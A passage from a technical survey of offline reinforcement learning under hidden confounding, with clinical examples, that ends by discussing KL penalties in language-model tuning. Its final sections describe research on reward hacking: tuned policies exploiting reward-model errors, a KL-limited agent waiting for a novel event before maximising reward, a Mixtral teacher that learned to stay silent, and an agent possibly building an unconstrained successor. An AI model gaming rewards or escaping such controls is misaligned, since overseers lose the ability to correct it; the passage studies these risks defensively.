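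*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) used CQL to learn a policy for steroid treatment, but warns that CQL "cannot remove treatment-selection bias, residual confounding, or measurement error". The 17 recorded variables may not capture clinicians' judgement, antibiotic decisions or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. The study therefore presents the policy as a source of hypotheses rather than a causal treatment rule.

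On the first day, the policy would have given steroids to 55 percent of patients in the main database, where clinicians treated 63 percent, and to 22 percent in a second database, where clinicians treated 47 percent. Confounding by severity would push the policy toward giving steroids to fewer patients. The policy could also be right, since the benefit of steroids in sepsis is disputed.

The estimated values in the main database, 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for the clinicians, do not settle the question. They are also hard to reconcile with the rewards, which are 1 for survival and −1 for death, plus at most 0.15 a day for seven days for improving measurements. Since 38.6 percent of the patients died, the clinicians' average could hardly have exceeded 1.3.

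### Logs that are unconfounded by design

Some logs have no hidden confounders because a computer system chose the actions and its operators know everything that influenced the choice. Let x be the inputs that the system read and ε the random numbers it drew, so that its action is a = f(x, ε). Exchangeability then holds given x under these conditions:

1. The log stores every input as it stood at the moment of decision, or the probability that the system gave to each available action.
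2. The analysis uses all of those inputs or those probabilities.
3. The random numbers have no connection with the outcome.
4. The logged action is the one the system chose, with no human override.

Severity may still be missing from x and affect survival. But it cannot confound the logged data once we account for x, because the system could respond only to x.

The second condition is easy to break. Suppose an older system used a severity score to treat 90 percent of severe cases and 10 percent of mild ones. If the analyst leaves the score out of the state, the estimates return to 63.5 and 84 percent. The analyst can correct them without the score by using the stored treatment probabilities. Of 1,000 patients, the system treated 450 severe cases, each with probability 0.9, and 50 mild cases, each with probability 0.1. Weighting these patients by 1/0.9 and 1/0.1 makes each group count as 500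 and gives the correct survival rate under treatment, 77.5 percent.

Operators should therefore store the probabilities at the time of the decision. An analyst who has only the inputs must estimate how the system responds to them. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) stresses that this can be extremely hard when there are many inputs and a small change in them greatly alters the probabilities. A randomised trial avoids this difficulty because the investigators set the probabilities themselves.

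Systems that follow a fixed rule can meet all four conditions and still fail positivity. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) develops a way to learn from such systems from cases near the boundary, where a small change in the inputs would have changed the decision. It applies the method to the eligibility rules for US hospital relief funding during the pandemic and finds that the money had little effect on hospitals' COVID-19 activities. Results from cases near a boundary may not apply to patients far from it.

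Human overrides can bring hidden confounding back. If clinicians overrule the system for patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, the final treatment again depends on information missing from the log. *Algorithm as Experiment* advises operators to store the system's recommendation even when a person overrides it. Analysts can then compare patients by what the system recommended, which the clinicians did not influence. Without further assumptions, that comparison gives the effect of *recommending* a treatment to clinicians who sometimes decline it, not the effect of the treatment itself.

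Systems that choose at random in ordinary use can provide many such comparisons. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes logging, next to each item a user saw, another item the algorithm could have shown instead and the relative probability of the two. These data identify average effects even if hidden factors shape both the users' preferences and the pair of items. Operators can often obtain these data by rerunning the algorithm, or from the probabilities that a generative model computes for each piece of text. The averages cover only pairs that the current algorithm would produce. They can help a company decide whether to steer that algorithm towards a certain kind of content, but a very different algorithm could have different effects.

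Ordinary hospital logs seldom meet the four conditions, because the clinicians who make the decisions can see things about the patient that the log doesn't record. A hospital could create a log that meets the conditions by letting a system choose at random between treatments that clinicians consider equally suitable, and by recording the probabilities used.

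## Penalties for what more data cannot settle

Few hospitals will randomise treatments to get better data, so most learners must use existing records. If clinicians acted on unrecorded signs, several explanations fit those records equally well. A learner can then be pessimistic about the explanations as well as about the limited number of records. For each policy, it calculates the range of values that the explanations allow and uses the lowest. Statisticians call this *partial identification*. Adding records shrinks the penalty in Jin, Yang and Wang's theorem but does not narrow this range.

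### Bounds without assumptions

In the log where only the clinicians could see severity, half of the patients received treatment and 63.5 percent of them survived, while 84 percent of the untreated half survived. A policy of treating everyone also covers the untreated half, whose survival with treatment could, as in the earlier bounds, be anything from 0 to 100 percent:

treat: 0.5 × 0.635 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.3175 to 0.8175

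wait: 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.42 to 0.92

The true values, 0.775 and 0.60, lie inside these ranges. But with two actions and no assumptions, the ranges always overlap, so the analyst has to assume something to rank the actions. Here, treatment could save anywhere from 60 fewer to 40 more patients per hundred than waiting. The ends of that range differ from log to log, but they are always 100 percentage points apart.

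### A limit on the hidden factor

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan proposed in 2006, limits how strongly a hidden factor could have influenced the choice of action. Let e(s) be the probability of treatment given the recorded state, and e(s,u) the probability once we also know the hidden factor u. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, state the assumption as

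1/Λ ≤ [ e(s,u) / (1 − e(s,u)) ] / [ e(s) / (1 − e(s)) ] ≤ Λ

The *sensitivity parameter* Λ is the largest factor by which u can raise or lower the odds of treatment. A value of 1 means there is no hidden confounding. If clinicians treat half of the patients with a given record, Λ = 2 lets u move that probability anywhere between 33 and 67 percent, and Λ = 9 anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. In the example, clinicians treat 90 percent of severe cases and 10 percent of mild ones, so the correct Λ is 9. If they treated every severe case, no finite Λ would be large enough.

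By Bayes' theorem, the same Λ means that any kind of patient can be at most Λ times as common in the treated group as in the untreated group, or the reverse. Among the treated, 63.5 percent survived and 36.5 percent died. With Λ = 9, at least 63.5/9 = 7.1 percent of the untreated patients would therefore have survived with treatment, and at least 36.5/9 = 4.1 percent would have died. Their survival rate with treatment is thus between 7.1 and 95.9 percent. Averaging this with the 63.5 percent for the treated half gives a survival rate of 35.3 to 79.7 percent for treating everyone. The same steps give 46.7 to 91.1 percent for waiting.

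| Λ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if everyone waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 54–70% | 80–87% |
| 2.3 | 46–74% | 74–89% |
| 4 | 40–77% | 60–90% |
| 9 | 35–80% | 47–91% |
| No limit | 32–82% | 42–92% |

The ranges first touch at a Λ of about 2.3, which is the ratio of the two death rates in the log (36.5/16). A hidden factor much weaker than the real one is therefore enough to leave the ranking undecided. The analyst still has to subtract an ordinary penalty for sampling error. With 10,000 records of each action, that penalty is about one percentage point, while the range for treatment at Λ = 9 is 44 points wide.

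### Choosing when the ranges overlap

The most direct form of pessimism picks the action with the highest lower bound. At Λ = 9 that action is waiting, with a lower bound on survival of 46.7 percent against 35.3 percent for the other action. This bound is valid, since the actual survival rate under waiting would be 60 percent. But waiting is still worse than current practice, under which 73.75 percent of patients survive. Raising Λ does not help, because both actions are equally common, so their lower bounds fall together and waiting has the higher one at every value.

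Another kind of caution compares policies by *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of some alternative. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against a fixed baseline, such as the present standard of care. Their motivating case is hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies suggested that it cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 percent, and doctors prescribed it for prevention. A large randomised trial then had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease had become more common in that group, and prescriptions fell by 80 percent. A rule that departs from the baseline only on strong evidence would have favoured not prescribing.

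Jin, Xu and colleagues work out what such a rule does when there is no restriction on the form of the policy. It treats if the whole range for the effect of treatment lies above zero, withholds treatment if the whole range lies below zero, and otherwise keeps the baseline. In the example, at Λ = 9, the effect lies between −55.8 and +33.1 points, so the baseline decides everything:

| Rule | Recommendation | True survival |
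|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case survival | Wait | 60% |
| Smallest worst-case regret against always waiting | Wait | 60% |
| The same, against a copy of the clinicians | Treat a random half | 68.75% |
| The same, against always treating | Treat | 77.5% |
| Smallest worst-case regret against the best policy | Treat a random 37% | 66.5% |
| Highest worst-case survival, with the option of leaving clinicians in charge | Leave them in charge | 73.75% |

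The rule in the fifth row hedges by treating a share q of patients. It loses up to 55.8q points if waiting is better and up to 33.1(1 − q) points if treatment is better. These maximum losses are equal at q = 0.37.

The last row is an extension by Jin, Xu and colleagues, in which people may keep choosing as they did before. An analyst can calculate the average result of that option directly from the log, so its value is a single number, not a range. The rule overrides the clinicians only if an action's lower bound exceeds 73.75 percent. For waiting, this happens when Λ is below 2.3. An analyst who knew only that Λ was probably above 3 would therefore get the same advice as one who knew it was 9.

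### What "no harm" depends on

Kallus and Zhou prove that the true regret of their policy against the baseline is at most its estimated worst-case regret plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. The baseline is one of the candidate policies and has zero regret against itself, so the chosen policy's estimated worst-case regret is at most zero. The chosen policy therefore does no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error.

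The guarantee holds only if Λ is large enough. Suppose the baseline in the example is to treat everyone and the analyst sets Λ at 2. Treatment then appears to save at most 72.6 percent of patients, and waiting at least 76 percent. The rule switches to waiting with a guaranteed gain of 3.4 percentage points, but the share of patients saved actually falls by 17.5 points.

The other requirement is a baseline that someone can still carry out. The clinicians' practice depends on severity, so the nearest available baseline is the copy that treats a random half of patients. A policy no worse than that copy could still lead to five more deaths per hundred patients than the hospital has now. The clinicians' practice can serve as the baseline only if they stay in charge and still see what they saw before.

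An old computer system is easier to use as a baseline, because it can keep running. Suppose that a system gave a drug to every patient with a severity score of 50 or more and to nobody else. Since it used only the score, the log has no hidden confounder, but it also has no treated patients below 50. Jin, Xu and colleagues mention work by Ben-Michael and co-authors, among others, that handles such missing evidence by restricting the shape of the outcome function. Suppose 70 percent of patients with a score of 50 survive with the drug, and assume that this rate changes by at most one percentage point for each point of the score. At a score of 45, between 65 and 75 percent would then survive with the drug. If 60 percent survive there without it, the new policy can safely extend treatment to them. At a score of 35 the range is 55 to 85 percent, so if 72 percent survive without the drug, treatment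 might lower survival and the old rule stays in force. The assumed limit on the slope takes the place of Λ here, and it cannot be confirmed from the log either.

### Choosing Λ

Analysts cannot calculate Λ from the log, but they can compare it with the effects of recorded variables. One method leaves out each recorded variable in turn and measures how much the estimated odds of treatment change. Jin, Xu and colleagues applied it to 3,826 American children, of whom 755 had attended Head Start, a federal preschool programme for poor families. Leaving out gender changed the odds by a factor of about 1.5 and leaving out family income by 3.6, so they set Λ at 3.6. A policy learned without regard to confounding assigned no child to Head Start, whereas the robust policy assigned a disadvantaged group to it. That result fits the programme's purpose, though nobody has tested whether these children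 would do better under the robust policy. The method also assumes that the hidden factor mattered no more than the strongest recorded one, but in an intensive care unit, a doctor's bedside impression could matter more than any single measurement.

Their other application used a job training study that randomly assigned eligibility to 9,223 applicants, about 23 percent of whom did not follow their assignment. The random assignment gives separate bounds on the effect of training, so the researchers raised Λ until the sensitivity bounds were at least as cautious as those bounds for 80 percent of people. The resulting Λ was 4.5 for the rule that maximises worst-case earnings and 2.5 for the rule that maximises the guaranteed gain over no training. At those values, both rules train hardly anyone. Ignoring confounding leads to training nearly everyone. A minimax-regret policy based on the random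 assignment, though also cautious, trains about 96 percent.

### Sharper estimates of the worst case

A bound can also be wider than its own assumptions require. In weighting methods, each treated patient represents some untreated ones too. With Λ = 9, a treated patient in the example can represent between 1.11 and 10 patients, and the average must be 2 because half of the patients received treatment. Kallus and Zhou rescale the weights afterwards but do not enforce that average. Their method can therefore give every death a weight of 10 and every survivor a weight of 1.11, or the reverse. The resulting range for survival under treatment is 16 to 94 percent, which is wider than the range with no assumptions.

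Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, reweight the recorded outcomes with weights that average 1, as do Jin, Xu and colleagues. For a continuous outcome and Λ = 9, the worst case for patients who did not receive an action gives the worst tenth of the recorded outcomes a weight of 9 and the rest a weight of 1/9 (0.1 × 9 + 0.9/9 = 1). No other admissible weights give a lower result. Both groups also correct the estimate for errors in the fitted models of treatment and outcome.

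Hess and colleagues ran simulations in which they gave the robust methods the true Λ. When confounding was weak (Λ = 2), an ordinary estimator that ignores confounding gained 1.30 over a random policy, compared with 1.12 for their new method. At Λ = 10, the ordinary estimator gained 0.07, Kallus and Zhou's method 0.16 and the new method 0.64. The new method also remained useful when the assumed Λ was far from the true one.

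They then deliberately introduced confounding into data from a randomised stroke trial. In the training data, they dropped 60 percent of untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60 percent of aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method gave the best policy at Λ = 24, but dropping this many patients corresponds to a Λ of only about 2 if the trial's four treatments were equally common. The best-performing Λ may therefore be a poor guide to how strong the confounding was, and a hospital could not have found that Λ without a trial to check against.

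Hess and colleagues describe maximising worst-case value and minimising worst-case regret against a baseline as equivalent. Jin, Xu and colleagues show that the two can differ for any Λ above 1, and the table of rules above supports their result.

### Longer courses of treatment

The unavoidable error grows when decisions come in sequences. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* proves this with pairs of worlds that produce identical logs. Suppose a treatment works only at favourable moments, which clinicians can recognise but the log does not record. In the first world, 40 percent of moments are favourable, and clinicians treat at 60 percent of those moments and 40 percent of the others. In the second, 60 percent are favourable, and clinicians treat at 40 percent of those moments and 60 percent of the others. In both worlds, half of the recorded treatments fall at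 favourable moments, so the log shows a 50 percent success rate. A policy that always treats would succeed 40 percent of the time in the first world and 60 percent in the second. Over 13 decisions, that is an expected difference of 2.6 successes, although Λ is only about 1.6.

No estimate can converge to the right value in both worlds, however much data it uses. A learner can at most compute a lower bound. When Λ = 1 + ε for a small positive ε, the paper proves that some error of order εH is unavoidable over H decisions, and that the error of its own bounds is at most of order εH². If the εH² rate applies, doubling the length of treatment can quadruple the necessary caution.

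These results assume that the hidden factor changes independently at every step. If it lasts, as severity does, limiting Λ is not enough. The paper constructs a problem where the people in the log ignored the hidden factor completely, so Λ is 1, and the new policy is at most twice as likely as they were to take any action. The standard method of estimating a policy's Q-values still fails badly, because its estimate grows no faster than log H while the true value grows in proportion to H. The recorded state is not sufficient here, and Λ does not capture this because it measures only what influenced the choice of action.

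### Comparing several possible worlds

Formulas for the worst case are difficult to apply to long treatments with many variables. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, instead train several models that all reproduce the log but differ in what they assume about the hidden factor. They call each one a *compatible world*, w, and treat disagreement between worlds as a separate kind of uncertainty. With θ for the parameters of the value model within a world, the variance of an estimated Q splits into

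Var(Q) = E_w E_θ[ Var(Q | θ, w) ] + E_w[ Var_θ( E[Q | θ, w] ) ] + Var_w( E[Q | w] )

The terms are, in order, chance in the outcomes, uncertainty from limited data, and what the paper calls *delphic* uncertainty. The second term vanishes with unlimited data, but the delphic term remains.

To build a world, the method trains a network to estimate the hidden factor z from a patient's whole record. Two other models use that estimate to predict which treatments the clinicians chose and how well the patient did. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes estimates that move away from an assumed starting distribution. Different starting distributions and network designs produce different worlds. For a new policy, the method reweights each world's predictions, computes the variance of Q across worlds, and subtracts λ times that variance from the target in conservative Q-learning, where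 λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the clinician example, the penalty's effect depends heavily on which worlds the method happens to find. In the true world, treating saves 77.5 percent of patients and waiting saves 60 percent. In a world where the clinicians in effect tossed a coin, treating saves 63.5 percent and waiting saves 84 percent. Across these two worlds, the variance is 0.0049 for treatment and 0.0144 for waiting. If λ is above about 22, the penalty outweighs waiting's 20.5-point lead in the coin-toss world, and the learner correctly treats. If the method also finds a third world that fits the log, in which treating saves 40 percent and waiting saves 90 percent, the variances become 0.024 and 0.017. Treatment then has the larger variance, so the penalty favours waiting at any strength.

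Pace and colleagues tested the idea on the sepsis simulator of Oberst and Sontag, hiding each patient's diabetes status from the learner. Delphic uncertainty rose with the strength of confounding and did not fall as the data grew. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment that diabetes confounded. They then used records of about 33,000 real intensive care stays to learn when to give fluids and vasopressors. To create confounding of a known kind, they removed up to 14 variables from the learner's data, including age, weight and diagnoses.

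| Variables hidden | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age only | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Surgical status only | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

Hiding all 14 variables lowered conservative Q-learning's score by 8.9 points, and the penalty recovered about a third of that loss. With nothing hidden, the 0.6-point difference between using the penalty and not using it was within the margin of error. The scores are estimates from the log, not results in patients, and they correct for the 14 variables, which the evaluators could see, but not for anything the hospital never recorded. Six clinicians who compared recommended actions without knowing their source also supported the method in confounded settings.

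Disagreement among a few trained worlds does not bound the worst case. If all the networks converge on similar explanations, the variance is small even though a very different explanation would fit the log just as well. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that they train only a subset of the compatible worlds, and Hess and colleagues call the approach a heuristic without theoretical guarantees. An analyst who needs a worst-case guarantee would still have to choose a Λ.

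Their measure of confounding also differs from Λ. It is the largest ratio between the *probabilities* of an action under two values of the hidden factor, and it is about 200 when all 14 variables are hidden. Both measures equal 9 in the clinician example, but if clinicians give a rare drug to 2 percent of one half of their patients and 0.1 percent of the other half, the ratio is 20 and Λ is about 11. A limit on one measure therefore cannot be used as a limit on the other.

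### Instruments

All the methods so far accept that the log cannot settle the answer. Some logs contain an instrument that can: in this setting, a recorded influence on the choice of action that has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the hospital's computer recommends treatment for a random half of patients, and clinicians sometimes follow the advice:

| | Severe cases treated | Mild cases treated | All treated | All survived |
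|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment recommended | 90% | 30% | 60% | 74.25% |
| Waiting recommended | 70% | 10% | 40% | 70.75% |

The recommendation raises the treatment rate by 20 points and survival by 3.5. Dividing 3.5 by 20 gives a benefit of 17.5 points per treated patient, which equals the true difference in survival between treating everyone and treating no one. The analyst can calculate this from the last two columns without knowing who was severely ill.

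Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to sequences of decisions. Given the recorded state, they assume that

1. the instrument changes how likely each action is;
2. it is independent of the hidden factor;
3. it affects rewards and later states only through the action;
4. it shifts the probability of an action by the same amount whatever the hidden factor is;
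5. neither the instrument nor the hidden factor depends on what happened at earlier steps.

The fourth condition can fail without any sign in the totals. If the recommendation never changed the treatment of severe cases but raised the rate among mild ones from 10 to 50 percent, the overall treatment rate would still rise by 20 points. Survival would rise by only 1 point, so the benefit would appear to be 5 points per treated patient. That figure is correct for mild cases and far too low for everyone else. In the job training study, 65 percent of eligible people and 1 percent of the others took part. Motivation probably affected who took up the offer, so the same problem could arise. The fifth condition is hard to accept in intensive care, because it rules out unrecorded severity that lasts from hour to hour.

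Once the instrument has removed the confounding, only ordinary statistical uncertainty remains, which pessimism can handle. Fu and colleagues keep every value function and every model of the instrument that fits the data acceptably well, then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. Like the standard theorem, one version requires the log to cover only the best policy. Its loss shrinks roughly as 1/√(NT) for N patients with T decisions each.

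This method needs more data when the instrument is weak. In the example, their formula gives a weight of +10 to each treated patient the computer recommended for treatment and −10 to each treated patient it did not. The weighted average comes to the correct 77.5 percent, but the analyst needs about 35 times as many patients as an evenly split trial would need for the same precision.

### Proxies and data from elsewhere

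A hidden factor may also leave traces in other variables. Imagine that the log contains a laboratory value, high in 80 percent of severe cases and 20 percent of mild ones, and a note of whether a nurse called the doctor, which happened in 70 percent of severe cases and 30 percent of mild ones. The analyst knows none of these percentages but can see the following:

| Treated patients | Survived | High laboratory value |
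|---|---|---|
| Nurse called | 61.6% | 77.3% |
| Nurse did not call | 67.2% | 67.6% |

As with missing rewards, the solution is a bridge function. Here it is a number h for each laboratory result such that the average of h matches survival in both rows:

0.773 h(high) + 0.227 h(low) = 0.616

0.676 h(high) + 0.324 h(low) = 0.672

The solution is about 0.48 for a high value and 1.07 for a low one. Half of all patients have a high value, so the average of h over everyone is 0.775, the true survival rate under treatment.

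This works only if, among patients of equal severity, the nurse's call has no connection with survival or the laboratory value, and treatment does not change the laboratory value. The call and the laboratory value must also vary with severity in enough distinct ways to tell its levels apart, a requirement called *completeness*. A yes-or-no laboratory value could not stand in for a hidden factor with three levels that affect survival in unrelated ways. The two rows of the table are also fairly similar, so small errors in the percentages lead to large errors in h.

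*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines such methods across several logs to learn a policy for a new setting. Suppose another hospital has no treatment records but knows that 68 percent of its patients have a high laboratory value. Averaging the same h over its patients gives 0.68 × 0.48 + 0.32 × 1.07, or about 67 percent survival if it treats everyone. This estimate is correct if 80 percent of its patients are severely ill and if severity affects survival and the laboratory value in the same way at both hospitals. If the two laboratories used different thresholds for "high", the estimate would be wrong.

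The paper's general method uses instruments and proxies from different sources to identify the rewards and transitions of the target setting, then applies pessimism to the errors in estimating them. The penalty accounts for limited data, poor coverage and the added statistical error from moving between settings. It does not account for false assumptions about which relationships stay the same, so an analyst who doubts such an assumption has to widen the range separately.

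## Keeping a language model close to its base model

Developers who tune a language model on human preferences also learn from a record of past choices. A *base model*, trained to predict text, writes two responses to a prompt x, and a person marks the better one. From many such comparisons the developers fit a *reward model*, r̂(x,y), which gives any response y a score. They then use reinforcement learning to turn the base model into a policy π that maximises

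E_π[ r̂(x,y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a reference policy, usually the base model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] over responses sampled from π. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

This KL penalty resembles pessimism in two ways. It subtracts something from an estimated reward, and it keeps the policy inside a support. The policy that maximises the objective has the same form as in Lim and colleagues' safe-support method, with the base model in place of a controller that engineers have checked:

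π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r̂(x,y) / τ )

The pessimistic penalty b shrinks as a response gets more ratings, but the KL penalty does not change. Suppose two responses have the same probability under the base model and the same estimated reward, but people have rated one of them 10,000 times and the other never. The KL penalty treats them alike, whereas b would be close to zero for the first and as large as possible for the second. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that needs both. It first subtracts b = √(4 log(2SA/δ) / N) from the average reward of a response with N ratings, where S and A are the numbers of prompts and responses and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. It then applies the exponential formula.

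Staying near the base model also protects users only if the base model tends to produce mostly harmless text. This condition is a form of positive data bias.

### The price of a rare output

Suppose the base model gives a certain harmful response once in a million conversations, and tuning raises that to once in a hundred. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an approximation for the KL cost of raising an output's probability from q to a much larger α:

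α · log(α / q) = 0.01 × log(10,000) ≈ 0.09 nats

A service with a million conversations a day would then produce the response 10,000 times a day instead of once. If the response were another million times less likely under the base model, the KL divergence from the base model would be only 0.23 nats.

Whether tuning has this effect depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose τ is 0.1 and all other responses have equal scores. The best policy then gives the harmful response about 2 percent of the time if the reward model overrates it by 1 point, and 99.8 percent of the time if the error is 2 points.

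Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are not exponentially rare. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy that gives responses with errors above t with probability 10/t adds at least 10 points to its average score. Its divergence from the base model is less than 0.1 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.0002 nats for t = 1,000,000. The same argument works with any larger number in place of 10, so the score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the responses get no better. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a KL penalty leads to good outcomes. A reward model with bounded scores also rules out the extreme failure.

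The two open reward models they tested appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the models would overrate. The best string was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the base model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The KL penalty is therefore a strong defence against gibberish. It penalises a fluent but harmful sentence much less, because the base model is far more likely to produce one.

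### Predicting people in new situations

A base model only approximates the people who wrote its training text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why this matters for safety in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model and the tuned policy both give it a probability of 0.1 percent. The tuned policy's divergence from the base model is zero, and the people's divergence from the base model is 0.001 nats. But the tuned policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do. Training a base model makes KL(people ‖ base) small, but this doesn't limit KL(tuned policy ‖ people).

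Cohen and colleagues then consider an ideal predictor that uses Bayes' rule and averages over every computable model of how people act. A model that takes a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simple models count for more. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any model that fits the record of trusted behaviour, and any event E that has never happened.
2. Another program makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
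3. This program is longer by only Δ bits, enough to describe the reward, the event and a few details of the search.
4. Both programs have predicted the whole record equally well, so no amount of past data has changed their relative weights. The predictor must keep at least a 2^−Δ share of its probability on reward-maximising behaviour after E.

An agent with a KL penalty can wait for E and then behave in that way. The total penalty is at most about Δ bits, however long the agent continues, because each unusual action makes the unusual program more credible and so makes the next unusual action more probable. If Δ were 20, the reserved share would be about one in a million and the total penalty would be at most 14 nats.

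The people's good conduct does not affect this bound. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A count-based penalty would be largest after E, because the data contain no records of that situation, whereas the KL penalty protects least after E, because a predictor that reflects its uncertainty spreads its probability widely.

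They do not conclude that another measure of distance would be better. Under a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even if the reference perfectly imitates the trusted people. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference.

### A teacher who says nothing

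To look for this effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to play a teacher in a chat. The untuned base model played the student. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers built the teacher so that its divergence from the base model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

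When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, evidently more than conversation usually earned. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats, but the base model then predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it shifted toward the same behavior with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time.

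A budget of 10 nats lets a tuned policy do in every conversation something that the base model does in only one of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks with silence. If they are right, the tuned policy was further from real teachers than from the base model's imitation of them. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies, so a low divergence per token does little to prevent them.

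The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a tuned policy can steer a predictor into simple behaviour while incurring only a small penalty for departing from the base model. But silence was simple for reasons other than its high reward, and Cohen and colleagues say they have not confirmed that earning a high reward makes behaviour simple. The outcome was also bad but not catastrophic, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor.

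### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead of the penalty. Their *pessimistic imitator*, from earlier work, takes the models that are still plausible given the record and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one plausible model gives three actions probabilities of 70, 30 and 0 percent, and another gives 60, 20 and 20 percent. The imitator gives them 60, 20 and 0 percent, and asks a person for help with the remaining 20 percent probability.

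If the true description of the trusted people is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely they are to do something. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then also within that divergence of the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This applies pessimism, in Jin, Yang and Wang's sense, to what people would do instead of to what an action is worth.

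Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble includes every relevant explanation. The guarantee also covers only actions that the trusted people never take in a given recorded situation. If a nurse gives potassium only after a blood test that the record omits, the nurse does sometimes give potassium in the situation as recorded, so the imitator may permit it without the test.

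*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with *mentors*, trusted people or systems that can take over from the agent. The agent maximises its expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes that trying anything new could lower its reward far more than raise it.

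A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2 percent chance of permanent maximum loss is enough to trigger this. A mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from the mentors without exploring by itself. These random periods slowly get longer.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a result about performance and another about safety. Among the first T steps, the number from which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3). And if

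L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent never brings about event E before a mentor has done so. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E from the history, and C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit needed to describe a danger therefore doubles the required L.

The share of steps that mentors control shrinks to zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule in the proof, mentors would still control about 70 percent of steps after a million steps and about a quarter after a billion. The agent is also uncomputable, and it avoids beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor could be powerless to stop. The safety result also doesn't cover harm that leaves no trace in the agent's history, because no program could recognise it there.

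### What the coverage theorems add

Another line of theory asks how many records a learner needs when its objective includes the KL term. Ordinary pessimism has a loss that shrinks like 1/√n with n records. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved that with a KL term the loss can shrink like 1/n, and that single-policy coverage is both sufficient and necessary for this. Their algorithm also subtracts an uncertainty penalty. For problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, Ji and colleagues found the rates up to logarithmic factors:

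| KL penalty | Loss after n records |
|---|---|
| Strong | S·A·C / (τn) |
| Weak | √( S·A·C / n ) |

C is the concentrability of the best policy. No algorithm can do better in the worst case. If S·A·C is 100 and the log has 10,000 records, the loss is on the order of 0.01 when τ = 1 and 0.1 when τ is below about 0.1.

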